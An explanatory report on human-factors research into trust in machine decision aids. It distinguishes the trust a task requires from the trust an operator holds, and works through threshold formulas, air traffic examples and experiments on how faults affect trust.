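# Demand for trust and supply of trust in human reliance on machine decision aids

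## What are the demand for trust and the supply of trust?

The demand for trust is the least trust a person would need to have in a machine to leave a piece of work to it. The supply of trust is the trust the person actually has in the machine. Both ideas belong to human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Researchers in that field have studied trust in machines since the 1980s, at first mostly in simulated industrial plants and more recently with artificial intelligence (AI). The two terms are not standard in the field, and most of the research covers only the supply of trust and whether it matches what the machine can do.

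Suppose an air traffic controller's software proposes a new route for an aircraft. How much the controller trusts the software depends on the software and the controller's experience of it. How much trust the controller would need to send the aircraft that way without checking also depends on what else is flying nearby, how bad a mistake would be, and whether there would be time to correct it. If the controller's trust in the software is 7 out of 10, a shortcut through empty sky may require only a 4, while a climb across another aircraft's path may require a 9. The controller then accepts the shortcut but works out the climb by hand, even though their trust in the software is the same in both cases.

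Something similar happened in a European simulation trial of the 1990s. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review of trust in air traffic management (ATM), reports that the controllers in the trial liked the general idea of planning flights further ahead with computer tools. But one tool sometimes led the planning controllers to have an aircraft climb in front of another, at a safe distance. The tactical controllers, who had to carry out the plans, would not trust such a plan. They watched these aircraft closely and expected them to come too near each other. They may have trusted the tool less for climbs than for other things, or a climb in front of another aircraft may have required more trust than they had. Nobody in the trial measured trust, so the controllers' comments are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

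The usual questionnaire measures only the supply of trust. John Lee and Neville Moray, who ran some of the early experiments on trust in automation, asked their operators to answer "Overall, how much do you trust the system?" on a scale from 1 to 10. They had no matching question about the demand for trust, which is how much trust the job would need.

### The basic terms

A decision aid is a machine that recommends, warns, decides or acts within a task for which a person remains responsible. Kelly and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation. Near the bottom, the machine lists all the options. In the middle, it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and one level higher, the person has only a limited time to veto it. An intervention is a single act of the machine, such as a warning, a recommendation or a control action. The demand for trust usually concerns something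 about as narrow as one intervention, because an operator seldom has to decide whether to trust a machine in general.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives the most widely used definition of trust in this field: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. The condition of uncertainty and vulnerability matters because someone who has nothing to lose, or who does not depend on the machine at all, has no need to trust it.

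Reliance is the act of following the machine's advice or leaving the task to it, regardless of how the operator feels. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator can trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

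Over-reliance means relying on a machine when it would be better not to, and under-reliance means not relying on it when it would be better to. In an influential 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

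A missed fault does not prove that an operator relied too much on automation, because even the best possible schedule of checks lets some faults through. Kelly and colleagues describe Moray's re-examination of a well-known experiment on complacency, in which operators had failed to notice faults in reliable automation. Moray concluded that the operators had probably been checking it about as often as they should. The fair test of over-reliance is therefore whether relying was a poor choice given what the operator could have known.

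Warranted trust is the trust that the machine's actual performance in a given matter would justify. Calibration is the match between warranted trust and the trust the operator grants. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Calibration does not measure the demand for trust, so a controller may trust the route software exactly as much as its performance warrants and still refuse good proposals because they want more certainty than the matter requires.

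### Trust, trustworthiness and trusting behaviour

In everyday speech and in many studies, "trust" refers to several things at once. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) separate four of them in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Actual trustworthiness is what the system is really like, and perceived trustworthiness is a person's impression of that. Trust is the attitude that grows out of the impression, and trusting behaviour is what the person then does, such as delegating a task or changing a judgement after advice. Everett and colleagues collect cases that depart from the standard account, in which each of these leads to the next.

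A safe system may look unsafe, and an unsafe one may look safe. More important for the present subject, many studies have found people who report trusting an AI system but do not use it. Everett and colleagues suggest that anxiety about new technology may explain this, or a sense that using the system is risky. The second explanation describes a high demand for trust, since people had some trust but less than they needed to use the system. In one cross-cultural study, by contrast, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either. Perhaps following moral advice in an experiment requires very little trust because bad advice has no consequences for anyone, though the study does not test this explanation.

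*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar result from a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke on an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. Information about the system helped users judge how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. If trust alone drove reliance, the information should have changed that willingness, at least where it substantially changed users' opinion of the system.

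Questionnaires blur the distinction further. Everett and colleagues note that many combine questions about whether people trust a system with questions about whether it is reliable, and they doubt that anyone can, or even should, fully separate the two. Still, ratings of a system's ability do not perfectly match ratings of trust in it. A person's general readiness to trust also plays a part.

Some philosophers hold that trust is a relation between persons and depends on things like good will, which machines lack, so that "trust in AI" is at best a loose name for reliance. Everett and colleagues reply that this leaves open the psychological question of whether people trust machines. People do treat machines somewhat as social partners, and in one study participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The distinction between demand and supply depends little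 on this dispute, because someone who prefers to speak of confidence in a machine's performance can still ask how much confidence an operator has and how much the operator would want before handing the task to the machine.

### What "demand" can mean

"Demand for trust" can naturally be read in two ways. It can mean a threshold, the minimum trust an operator needs before handing a particular matter over to the machine. It can also mean dependence, where a situation demands trust from someone who has no real choice. For example, an air traffic controller with too many aircraft on the screen and no colleague free to help may take the software's route with little faith in it.

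The threshold and dependence predict different behaviour. If people have a threshold for trust, higher stakes (a bigger difference in value between a right and a wrong outcome) should make them slower to rely at the same level of trust. Kelly and colleagues cite an experiment by Victor Riley that fits this prediction. After the automation had failed, people took longer to switch it back on in high-risk situations than in low-risk ones. If dependence affects reliance, a heavier workload should make people quicker to rely, even if their trust doesn't rise. Lee and See accordingly list workload as an influence on reliance separate from trust, and Parasuraman and Riley name trust, mental workload and risk as factors. Parasuraman and Riley add that these factors interact, and that people differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use automation and when.

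Reducing the workload could reveal whether a controller accepted a route because trust had cleared the threshold or because there was no time to check it. When traffic thinned out, a controller who trusted the aid enough would keep accepting such routes, while one who had lacked time would go back to checking them. In a real emergency, both influences are likely to be present because stakes and workload rise together. Higher stakes discourage reliance, while a heavier workload encourages it. An observer who sees only whether the operator relied on the aid cannot tell how strong either influence was.

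A heavy workload does not always lead operators to rely on the machine, though. Lee and See point out that switching automation on takes effort, which may outweigh the benefit. Kelly and colleagues cite the engineer Inagaki's argument that when events move too fast for an operator to adjust their trust or decide, the machine must have the authority to act by itself. Whether the machine acts then does not depend on the operator's threshold.

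Here, the demand for trust, or "required trust", always means the threshold. Need for help is the pressure to hand work over that comes from workload, lack of time or lack of an alternative. Self-confidence is distinct from both and means the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without the machine. A controller may be short of time and still be sure they can do the job better than the software.

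### What "supply" can mean

"Supply" is also ambiguous, and the market metaphor makes it more so. In a market, the maker supplies the product, so "supply of trust" suggests something that comes with the machine, such as test results, certificates, explanations of its output or a good safety record. Much AI policy is based on a similar idea. For instance, the European Commission's guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, which are properties that developers can try to build in.

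However, reasons for trust are different from trust itself, so a firm could add reasons to trust its product without making users trust it more. Everett and colleagues write that engineers may be able to program systems that are objectively safe and reliable, but "they cannot program trust", because trust is an impression that people form. For example, developers often add explanations so that users can see how a system reached its answer, but the evidence on whether this increases trust is mixed.

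The supply of trust is the trust that the operator grants, or "granted trust". The operator also sets the demand for trust, so no price makes the two match. In a market, a shortage tends to push the price up until supply equals demand. Without a price, a controller whose trust in the route software falls short of what a climb requires can go on planning climbs by hand for an entire career.

### Where the terms come from

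The earliest known use of "demand for trust" in this field concerns fighter aircraft. In 1988 Taylor studied technical decisions in what military researchers called the human-electronic crew, which Wright Laboratory, a US Air Force research centre, later described as one human and one electronic member. According to Kelly and colleagues, Taylor collected subjective ratings and found that the demand for trust was associated with perceived risk and with the probability of bad consequences. They take this to mean that relying on another person or system for risky decisions requires a lot of trust. This is the threshold reading, or close to it. However, subjective ratings cannot show that crews with a higher demand for trust relied less.

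"Supply of trust" has no such precursor, and no founding text is known for the two terms as a pair. A 2026 essay discusses supplied and demanded trust, but earlier research centred on calibration. Mehrotra and colleagues trace that research to Bonnie Muir, who in 1987 proposed a model for calibrating people's trust in decision aids, and they say that Lee and See built on 1998 work by Marvin Cohen and colleagues. Lee and See credit Cohen's group with the idea of resolution, meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable machines. Resolution concerns the supply of trust and its fit with the machine. One part of Muir's proposals is closer to a demand for trust. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as including ways for users to adjust their criteria of trustworthiness, which are at least related to thresholds.

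The title of Beltrão and colleagues' paper sounds like a question about demand. They surveyed 711 people about facial recognition by the police and 227 about paying by face scan, and matched scores on a nine-item questionnaire to verbal descriptions of trust. They argue that trust should generally be moderate to high, and that complete trust may be a warning sign. This is useful for spotting extremes, but it doesn't establish whether a particular payment requires more trust than a particular arrest, and Beltrão and colleagues insist that the scores need interpreting in context. Their questionnaire also averages perceived risk into the trust score, together with items on competence, benevolence and legal or other safeguards. The score may therefore change because the use seems more or less dangerous, even if the person's opinion of the machine's competence hasn't changed.

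The closest equivalent to the demand for trust and the supply of trust comes from research on organisations. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman wrote in 1995 that a person compares their trust with the perceived risk of the situation, and takes the risk if trust "surpasses the threshold of perceived risk". Computer scientists, including Stephen Marsh as early as 1994, have also put such thresholds into formulas. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) build a simple model on the same comparison between trust and perceived risk. Their example is a driver who says they trust the navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, but then stays on the usual road.

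However, "risk" can mean the danger of relying on the machine or the danger of doing without it. Wisniewski and colleagues use "perceived risk" for every attitude that does not concern the machine, including workload and self-confidence. In their worked example, an accident has blocked the road ahead, and the risk is that a driver who ignores the machine will arrive late. The worse the delay looks, the more reason the driver has to follow the machine. In Taylor's fighter crews, perceived risk was associated with a greater demand for trust. Studies of "risk" are therefore relevant to required trust only once it is clear which danger is meant.

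## How much trust does relying on a machine require?

An operator deciding whether to rely on a machine must weigh the danger of trusting it wrongly against the danger of doing without it. The sociologist Diego Gambetta used a similar comparison to explain trust between people. In 1988 he defined trust as a subjective probability, meaning one person's estimate, made before they can check, of how likely another is to do something that affects them. In *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, Furlong quotes him as adding that we call someone trustworthy when this probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them.

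The level of trust that reliance requires depends on the person and the circumstances. Gambetta, quoted in Marsh's *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), says that some people take risks more readily or tolerate disappointment better than others. He also expects the threshold to be higher when misplaced trust could do more harm than refusing to trust and doing nothing. For example, a soldier in a trench during an unspoken truce needs an extremely high degree of trust to walk about in sight of the enemy, because lying low is so much safer.

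James Coleman, another sociologist, put the comparison into a formula, which Furlong restates. If the other person behaves honestly with probability p, and the truster gains G if they do and loses L if they don't, trusting is worthwhile when G × p is greater than L × (1 − p), or equivalently, when p is greater than L/(G + L). The probability must be above 0.5 when the gain and loss are equal, and above 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain.

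According to Cook, in *Trust in Society*, Carol Heimer argues that how much trust a social situation requires depends on uncertainty, especially about other people's intentions and competence, and on vulnerability to what they do. In her view, traditional societies mostly try to reduce uncertainty, while modern societies more often reduce vulnerability with contracts and insurance. Her main case is Jane, an organisation that put American women in touch with physicians willing to perform abortions before the 1973 *Roe v. Wade* decision, when abortion was illegal. Jane interviewed the women afterwards about each physician's competence. This made later clients less uncertain, but an incompetent physician could still have hurt them just as badly.

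An undo button lowers the demand for trust in a decision aid because it makes the user less vulnerable to mistakes. Test results reduce the user's uncertainty and may change how much they trust the aid, but they don't lower the demand for trust, because a mistake would do as much harm as before.

Furlong describes Humphrey and Schmitz's version of Coleman's formula, which subtracts the cost of safeguards from the gain. Suppose the gain and the loss are both 20 and the safeguards cost 4. The safeguards raise the trust threshold from 0.50 to 0.56 if they don't reduce the loss, but lower it to 0.38 if they halve the loss.

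### When relying pays

Gambetta's soldier can lie low, but an operator usually has to act. If the software doesn't choose the aircraft's route, the controller has to, and controllers make mistakes too. A threshold for relying on machines must therefore account for how well the operator would do alone. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose a decision aid is right with probability p and the operator, working alone, is right with probability q. A right outcome is worth S more than a wrong one, so S stands for the stakes. Doing the task oneself also costs c in time and effort. If a wrong outcome counts as zero, relying on the machine is worth pS on average and doing the task oneself is worth qS − c. Relying pays when pS is greater than qS − c, and dividing by S gives the threshold:

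p > q − c/S

Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time (q = 0.80) and values the effort saved by relying on the machine at 2. At stakes of 20, the threshold is 0.80 − 2/20, or 0.70. The operator does better to leave the task to a machine that is right 75% of the time, even though they would make fewer mistakes themselves, because the saved effort is worth more than the expected loss from the extra mistakes. At stakes of 200, the same effort matters much less relative to the stakes, and the threshold rises to 0.79.

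This threshold never rises above 0.80, the operator's own accuracy, however high the stakes. In Coleman's formula, a large enough loss pushes the threshold close to 1, because someone who refuses to trust avoids the loss. But an operator who refuses to rely on the machine may still cause the same loss by making the same mistake. High stakes alone therefore don't justify rejecting a machine that is more accurate than the operator.

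The calculation gives the accuracy at which relying on the machine becomes worthwhile, but an operator may require higher or lower accuracy than that. Operators seldom know p or q, so they have to go by their beliefs about them. Their belief about q is their self-confidence, which experimenters have measured alongside trust. A questionnaire score for trust can't stand in for p, because someone who rates their trust at 7 out of 10 isn't saying that the machine is right 70% of the time.

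In this calculation, need for help can look like a low demand for trust. A heavy workload makes it harder to do the task oneself, so c rises and the threshold falls. Having no alternative changes q, which also lowers the threshold. Marsh says he would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. In *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of his later eCampusOntario textbook, he asks whether he would let his brother fly if everyone else were incapacitated. His brother would be no better a pilot, but nobody better would be available. c and q should therefore describe ordinary conditions, not a traffic peak or an emergency, so that need for help stays separate from required trust.

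*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold in different notation, defining the stakes as the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. It builds on a model from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2020). In one of that model's examples, the person never makes a mistake, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and solving the problem takes effort worth 0.5. The stakes are 2, so the threshold is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. Even someone who is always right does better by accepting the machine's answer if it has more than a 75% chance of being correct.

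Holstein and colleagues say people overrely on a machine when they follow it despite being more accurate themselves, even if the saved effort makes this rational. Whether it would be better not to rely on the machine depends on whose interests count. The operator benefits overall, but a patient harmed by the extra mistakes gains nothing from the operator's saved effort.

They propose paying people a bonus for right answers they work out themselves. If the bonus equals the cost of effort divided by the person's accuracy, it cancels the effort term. For the operator above, a bonus of 2/0.80, or 2.5, would raise the threshold back to 0.80. The bonus would not make the machine any worse, but the machine would have to be more accurate to be worth relying on.

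Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses with 180 people who classified 30 distorted images with advice from an AI system. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had solved the image themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for solving images on which the AI had low confidence. The third scheme reduced overreliance and improved results, while the second led people to sacrifice accuracy for the bonus. They may have done so because the second scheme could pay them more for ignoring the AI, even if it never made a mistake. Someone who is right four times out of five can expect 4.8 pence from solving an image, before counting the effort, but would earn only 3 from using a perfect AI's answer.

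### When a machine's mistake costs more

So far, a mistake has cost the same whoever made it. But a machine's mistake may be harder to put right, or the operator may get more blame for following bad advice than for an error of judgement. Let D be the extra cost of a machine error. Relying is then worth pS − (1 − p)D, and the threshold becomes:

p > (qS + D − c)/(S + D)

With the same operator, stakes of 20 and an extra cost of 20, the required accuracy is (16 + 20 − 2)/40, or 0.85. An operator who is right 80% of the time should therefore turn down a machine that is right 84% of the time. In general, it makes sense to require more accuracy from the machine than from oneself when the extra cost, D, is greater than c/(1 − q), which is 10 in this example.

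The effect of higher stakes now depends on whether D rises with them. If the stakes rise to 200 and D stays at 20, the threshold falls to 0.81, because D is now small relative to the stakes. If D also rises to 200, the threshold is almost 0.90. So someone who says they need more trust "because the stakes are high" may be thinking of D, the extra loss when the machine makes the error, and studies should measure the stakes and D separately.

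Relying on a machine can have drawbacks even when it is right. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who gives a first answer and can then switch to the AI's. If nobody can see whether the worker used the AI, they should switch whenever the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are. If an evaluator can see it and marks them down for it, they should sometimes keep an answer that is less likely to be right. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the penalty is equivalent to losing 10 percentage points of accuracy. A worker who is 75% sure of their own answer will keep it, because switching is worthwhile only if the AI is right at least 85% of the time. The penalty raises the worker's demand for trust even if they know exactly how accurate the AI is. A reward for using AI lowers that demand and can lead people to accept worse answers than their own.

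People may also refuse to rely on a machine because the worst outcome is intolerable, however good the average outcome is. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, agree that greater perceived risk calls for more trust, but they add a limit on acceptable damage. If the possible damage exceeds a person's limit, the person refuses, however unlikely the damage is and however much they stand to gain. More trust won't change this person's mind as long as failure remains possible, but reducing the possible damage might.

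### Accepting output without checking it

Operators often have a third option, which is to let the machine do the work and then check it. A controller can look over a proposed route before sending it to the pilot. Accepting output unchecked therefore has a separate trust threshold.

Suppose a check costs k and, if the machine has made an error, prevents the loss with probability d. The machine is wrong with probability 1 − p, so on average the check saves (1 − p)dS. Skipping it pays when this is less than k, which gives:

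p > 1 − k/(dS)

If the burden of a check is 1, the check catches nine errors in ten and the stakes are 20, the threshold for using the machine unchecked is 1 − 1/18, or about 0.94. A machine that is right 80% of the time is then easily good enough to use, but only with checks. At stakes of 200, the threshold is above 0.99. The operator's own accuracy doesn't limit this threshold, so higher stakes can raise it arbitrarily close to 1. This may be why an air traffic controller would want far more trust for a climb across another aircraft's path than for a shortcut through empty sky.

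Under this formula, the threshold for skipping the check also depends on how well the operator spots errors. If the operator catches only three in ten, the threshold falls from 0.94 to 0.83. The machine is just as likely to be wrong, but a check that misses most errors is less worth the trouble. The demand for trust can therefore be low because checking catches few errors, as well as because mistakes do little harm.

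This calculation assumes an error takes no effort to fix once found. More realistically, the operator would have to do the task again, with the usual effort and the usual 80% chance of getting it right. A caught error is then worth 14 instead of 20, and the threshold for skipping the check falls to 0.92. With the same figures, using the machine with a check is better than doing the task from scratch whenever the machine is right more than about 32% of the time. So this operator should ignore a very poor machine, check a mediocre one and leave the work to a very good one. The 0.70 threshold for choosing between relying on the machine and doing the task alone matters only if checking is impossible.

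*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes a simulation in which users can accept whatever the AI recommends, accept it only when the AI is confident, or solve the remaining cases themselves before looking at its advice. They can also set different thresholds for positive and negative readings. In medical screening, for example, a missed disease may be far worse than a false alarm. Suppose the stakes are 200 for a missed disease and 20 for a false alarm, and a check is equally burdensome and equally likely to catch an error in both cases. Skipping the check then makes sense only if an "all clear" is more than 99% likely to be right, while a positive reading needs to be only 94% likely. The operator's demand for trust therefore depends on what the machine reports.

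Marsh treats checking as a sign that trust has fallen short. In eCampusOntario's *Can We See It?*, another chapter of the textbook, he objects to Ronald Reagan's motto "trust, but verify", arguing that someone who has to verify doesn't have the trust they need. He calls this state "untrust", meaning trust that is positive but below the threshold. For example, his partner trusts him in general and would let him cook saag paneer, but would not let him operate on her brain. By this definition, an operator who uses a machine and checks its work is in a state of untrust, although they may be right to check.

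### Marsh's two formulas

Marsh developed his model for artificial agents, computer programs that have to decide whether to cooperate with one another, and tried it out in simulations. The model has one formula for how much trust an agent has in a situation and another for how much it needs, which makes it unusually close to the distinction between supply and demand. The first formula is:

trust held = utility × importance × estimated general trust

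Utility is what the truster stands to gain, and importance is how much the truster wants this particular thing to happen. Estimated general trust summarizes the truster's past experience with the other party. In Marsh's model, optimists use the highest value they remember, pessimists use the lowest, and realists use the average. General trust can be as low as −1, which is complete distrust, but it never reaches +1, because Marsh regards complete trust as blind faith.

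The second formula gives what Marsh calls the cooperation threshold:

trust needed = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

The truster cooperates if the trust held is greater than the trust needed. Suppose a controller rates the utility of the software's route at 0.8, its importance at 0.9, their general trust in the software at 0.7 and its competence at 0.8. The trust held is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.504. With a perceived risk of 0.4, the trust needed is 0.45 and the controller accepts the route. With a risk of 0.5, the trust needed rises to about 0.56 and the controller rejects the route, even though their trust in the software has not changed.

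Importance makes no difference to either decision because it multiplies both the trust held and the trust needed. Cancelling it leaves 0.56 against 0.50 in the first case and 0.56 against 0.625 in the second. The controller would make the same choices if the importance were 0.1 instead of 0.9. Marsh gives importance a large role in explaining the model, but in these two formulas it can change the decision only when it is zero.

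Marsh also considers whether importance should lower the threshold. An important task may need doing well, which calls for more trust, or it may need doing soon, which leaves less room to be choosy. He connects the second case with urgency and suggests dividing by importance instead of multiplying by it, so that importance no longer cancels. But he points out that the new formula gives higher thresholds than the old one for the same importance, because dividing by a number below 1 makes the result larger. In this report's terms, needing the task done well is a higher demand for trust, and needing it done soon is need for help.

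The textbook also lowers the threshold by subtracting the regret the truster expects to feel if the task doesn't get done. An expected regret of 0.1 would lower the controller's second threshold from 0.56 to 0.46, and they would accept the riskier route after all. This accounts for the danger of doing without the machine, which the original formula leaves out.

The two formulas also don't divide neatly into supply and demand. Utility is part of the trust held, so the controller "trusts" the software more when there is more to gain, even if their opinion of it is unchanged. Competence is part of the trust needed, although it describes the software. Both problems go away if the comparison is rearranged:

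general trust × perceived competence > perceived risk ÷ utility

The left side now describes the machine, and the right side describes the task. The controller makes the same decisions as before, so those decisions alone cannot show which arrangement is correct.

Perceived competence raises a further difficulty because Marsh sometimes calculates it from trust. If the truster knows the other party but has never seen it do this kind of task, he multiplies its average competence at other tasks by general trust. Suppose the software's average competence is 0.9 and the controller's general trust is 0.7, with a risk of 0.4 and everything else as before. Perceived competence is then 0.63, the trust held is 0.50 and the trust needed is 0.57, so the controller rejects the route. If general trust rises to 0.8, the trust held rises to 0.58 and the trust needed falls to 0.50, so the controller accepts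 the route. Attributing this to either supply or demand alone would be misleading, because the rise in general trust changed both.

Marsh's thesis added general trust to competence in the second formula. With the original figures, this lowers the trust needed to 0.24 at a risk of 0.4 and to 0.30 at a risk of 0.5, so the controller would accept both routes. But when general trust is negative, the formula can produce a negative threshold for a risky task with an incompetent partner, which Marsh calls nonsensical. He suggested removing general trust from the formula, and the textbook uses the earlier version.

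The threshold q − c/S avoids this problem because it doesn't contain the machine's accuracy. Before seeing a machine, someone can work out how accurate it would have to be, and a good record then changes only their estimate of how accurate it is. Marsh's numbers have no fixed meaning of this kind. A risk of 0.4 isn't a 40% chance of any particular event, and he describes his formulas as "the start of a conversation about how trust might look". They help show what a model of supply and demand has to keep separate, but an operator cannot use them to work out how much trust a particular task requires.

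### Is trust a quantity?

All of these models treat trust as an amount that can be large or small enough, but many philosophers think this misdescribes trust. In *Risk and Trust*, Nickel and Vaesen (2012) distinguish three conceptions of trust, and a threshold fits only the first well.

On the first conception, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, trust is a bet on what someone else will do. Nickel and Vaesen imagine the organiser of a protest group under a repressive government, wondering whether to invite a man called Ron. If Ron is loyal, the group gains a useful member, but if he isn't, the organiser may go to prison. The more she has to lose, the surer she needs to be of Ron. This is the same reasoning as Coleman's formula.

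Nickel and Vaesen think there is another problem with conceiving of trust as a bet. Suppose you hire a company to dredge a harbour. You study its record and methods, take out insurance and arrange to monitor every stage of the work. On this conception, you now have excellent grounds for trust, but most people would say that you don't fully trust the company, or that you no longer need to trust it as much.

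Separating the supply of trust from the demand for it removes part of this difficulty. Insurance and monitoring lower the trust you need, but they needn't raise your opinion of the company. Studying its record may well raise your opinion, and the remaining disagreement is about whether confidence that comes from such research should be called trust.

On the second conception, trust is an alternative to calculating risks. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that people trust in order to simplify a world too complex to assess, and others describe trust as a leap of faith in which people disregard certain dangers. A patient who agrees to an operation may not weigh the risks at all. Some reliance on machines could be like this. A pilot who has learned to obey a collision alarm at once doesn't estimate how likely it is to be right. Nickel and Vaesen report an objection from the philosopher Pamela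 Hieronymi, who argues that trusting someone means taking a view on whether they are trustworthy. If so, a person who knows of serious dangers and has done nothing to rule them out can't really trust the other person.

The third conception is moral. To trust someone is to expect them to meet a responsibility, and to feel betrayed or at least blame them if they don't. It would be odd to feel betrayed by a route planner, which is one reason some philosophers say that people rely on machines rather than trust them.

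Castelfranchi and Falcone object instead that a single probability hides the reasons behind it. One person may think a colleague is excellent but the task is nearly impossible, while another thinks the task is easy but the colleague is unreliable. Both may expect the same chance of success, yet one might delegate the task and the other might not. The first person needs an easier task, while the second needs a better colleague. This is a good objection to measuring trust with one number, but it is compatible with a threshold for delegation. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves say that trust comes in degrees but the decision to delegate doesn't, because trust is either sufficient or not.

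The reply to the philosophers is similar. A threshold model describes decisions to rely and need not describe everything that trust is. In the end, the controller either sends the aircraft along the proposed route or doesn't, whether their attitude to the software is a calculation, a habit or something like faith. Marsh makes the same point in eCampusOntario's textbook by comparing trust to light, which behaves both as a wave and as particles. Trust is a matter of degree while people are making up their minds, but once they have decided, they either trust or they don't.

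Furlong reports a stronger version of this reply from Richard Craswell, a legal scholar. Craswell argues that if people always act as a calculating person would, a theory of their behaviour can ignore what goes on in their heads. That assumption is doubtful. *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust* (Evans and Krueger, 2023) starts from research suggesting that people deciding whether to trust someone often give too little weight to how likely that person is to return the favour. In the paper's own studies, these expectations had more influence when people had them in mind and when the researchers supplied them as objective probabilities, especially precise ones. A decision aid that displays a precise confidence score might therefore lead people to act more like Craswell's calculating person than one that only gives advice, although these studies were about trust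 between people.

The disagreement can be partly tested. At the same level of trust, operators who rely on a machine only when their trust passes a threshold should rely on it less as the danger of doing so grows, whereas the danger may make little difference to those whose trust is a leap of faith. Nickel and Vaesen call the evidence from human relationships ambivalent, because people in experimental games sometimes rely on each other without any calculated reason to. For machines, the relevant experiments vary risk and workload and record whether people still rely on the machine.

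## What decides how much trust an operator grants?

An operator's trust in a machine depends on what the machine does, how it works and what it is for. Lee and See call these bases of trust performance, process and purpose. For air traffic software that proposes routes, performance is how good its past routes have been, process is the method it uses to find routes, and purpose is the job its makers intended it to do. A controller may know a lot about one of these and little about the others. On the first day, for example, the controller has no record to go by, but the manual may explain what the software is for.

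People infer what they don't know about a decision aid from what they do know. If an air traffic controller knows that software was built for crowded airspace, he or she may assume that it performs well there. Lee and See say that trust can be quite robust when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. A controller who knows only the software's record can't tell whether its first bad route makes others likely. One who also understands its method may see that the fault affects only flights in unusual winds, and keep trusting the software for other flights.

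In a 2015 review, Hoff and Bashir divided trust into dispositional, learned and situational trust. Dispositional trust is what a person brings to any machine from their personality, beliefs and background (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, 2023). Learned trust comes from experience with the particular machine. Situational trust depends on conditions at the time, such as the weather or the operator's mental load.

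An operator's disposition probably matters most at the start. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, presents a model in which general beliefs about machines shape a person's first impression, then lose influence as the person learns about the particular system. One such belief is that a machine should be perfect and that a single error is reason enough to abandon it. Other people's opinions can also affect trust. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after experiencing false alarms, but Lee and See describe an experiment in which gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect.

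Hoff and Bashir's category of situational trust can include changes in both the supply of trust and the demand for it. A controller who stops using the route software in a storm may believe that it handles storms badly, and so grant it less trust. Or they may think it is as accurate as ever but require more trust before using it, because a bad route would be harder to correct.

### How faults change trust

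Much of the evidence on learned trust comes from simulated factories, where researchers can make machines fail on purpose. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported two such experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Engineering students ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, rating their trust as they went along. They could control the plant's pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Muir and Moray varied how well the pump followed its settings and how well its display worked.

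The students' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that did no harm to the plant's output. Lee and See add that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. This makes sense if operators care about what they can do with a machine as well as how accurate it is. If a pump always delivers a fifth too little, the operator can set it higher. A fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

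Muir had expected trust to depend first on a machine's predictability, then on its dependability, and finally on faith that it would cope with future situations. She and Moray found the reverse order. Lee and See point out that the participants had read what the automation was for before they saw it work, so they could initially base their trust on its purpose but not on its performance. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the task with 12 male students and later with engineering students, and found neither order. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. The replication casts doubt on a fixed sequence of stages, but experience still affected trust, which again fell after faults and recovered when the machine ran without errors. However, the type of fault made relatively little difference, so Muir and Moray's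 result about small, unpredictable faults may not hold in general.

John Lee and Moray used a simulated orange juice plant to study how trust changes over time. Their participants rated their trust at the end of each of 60 trials, spread over three days. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings in 1992:

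trust now = 0.57 × previous trust − 0.74 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

Trust is measured on a scale from 1 to 10, and performance is a percentage of the best the plant could do. Faults have codes from 1 to 4, where 2 stands for an average error of 20% between what the operator set and what the machine delivered. If the plant runs steadily at 80% with no faults, trust settles at 9.1. If a 20% fault then appears for one trial without affecting performance, trust drops to 7.6 and recovers to 8.9 on the next trial. If the fault stays, trust keeps falling, to about 7.0.

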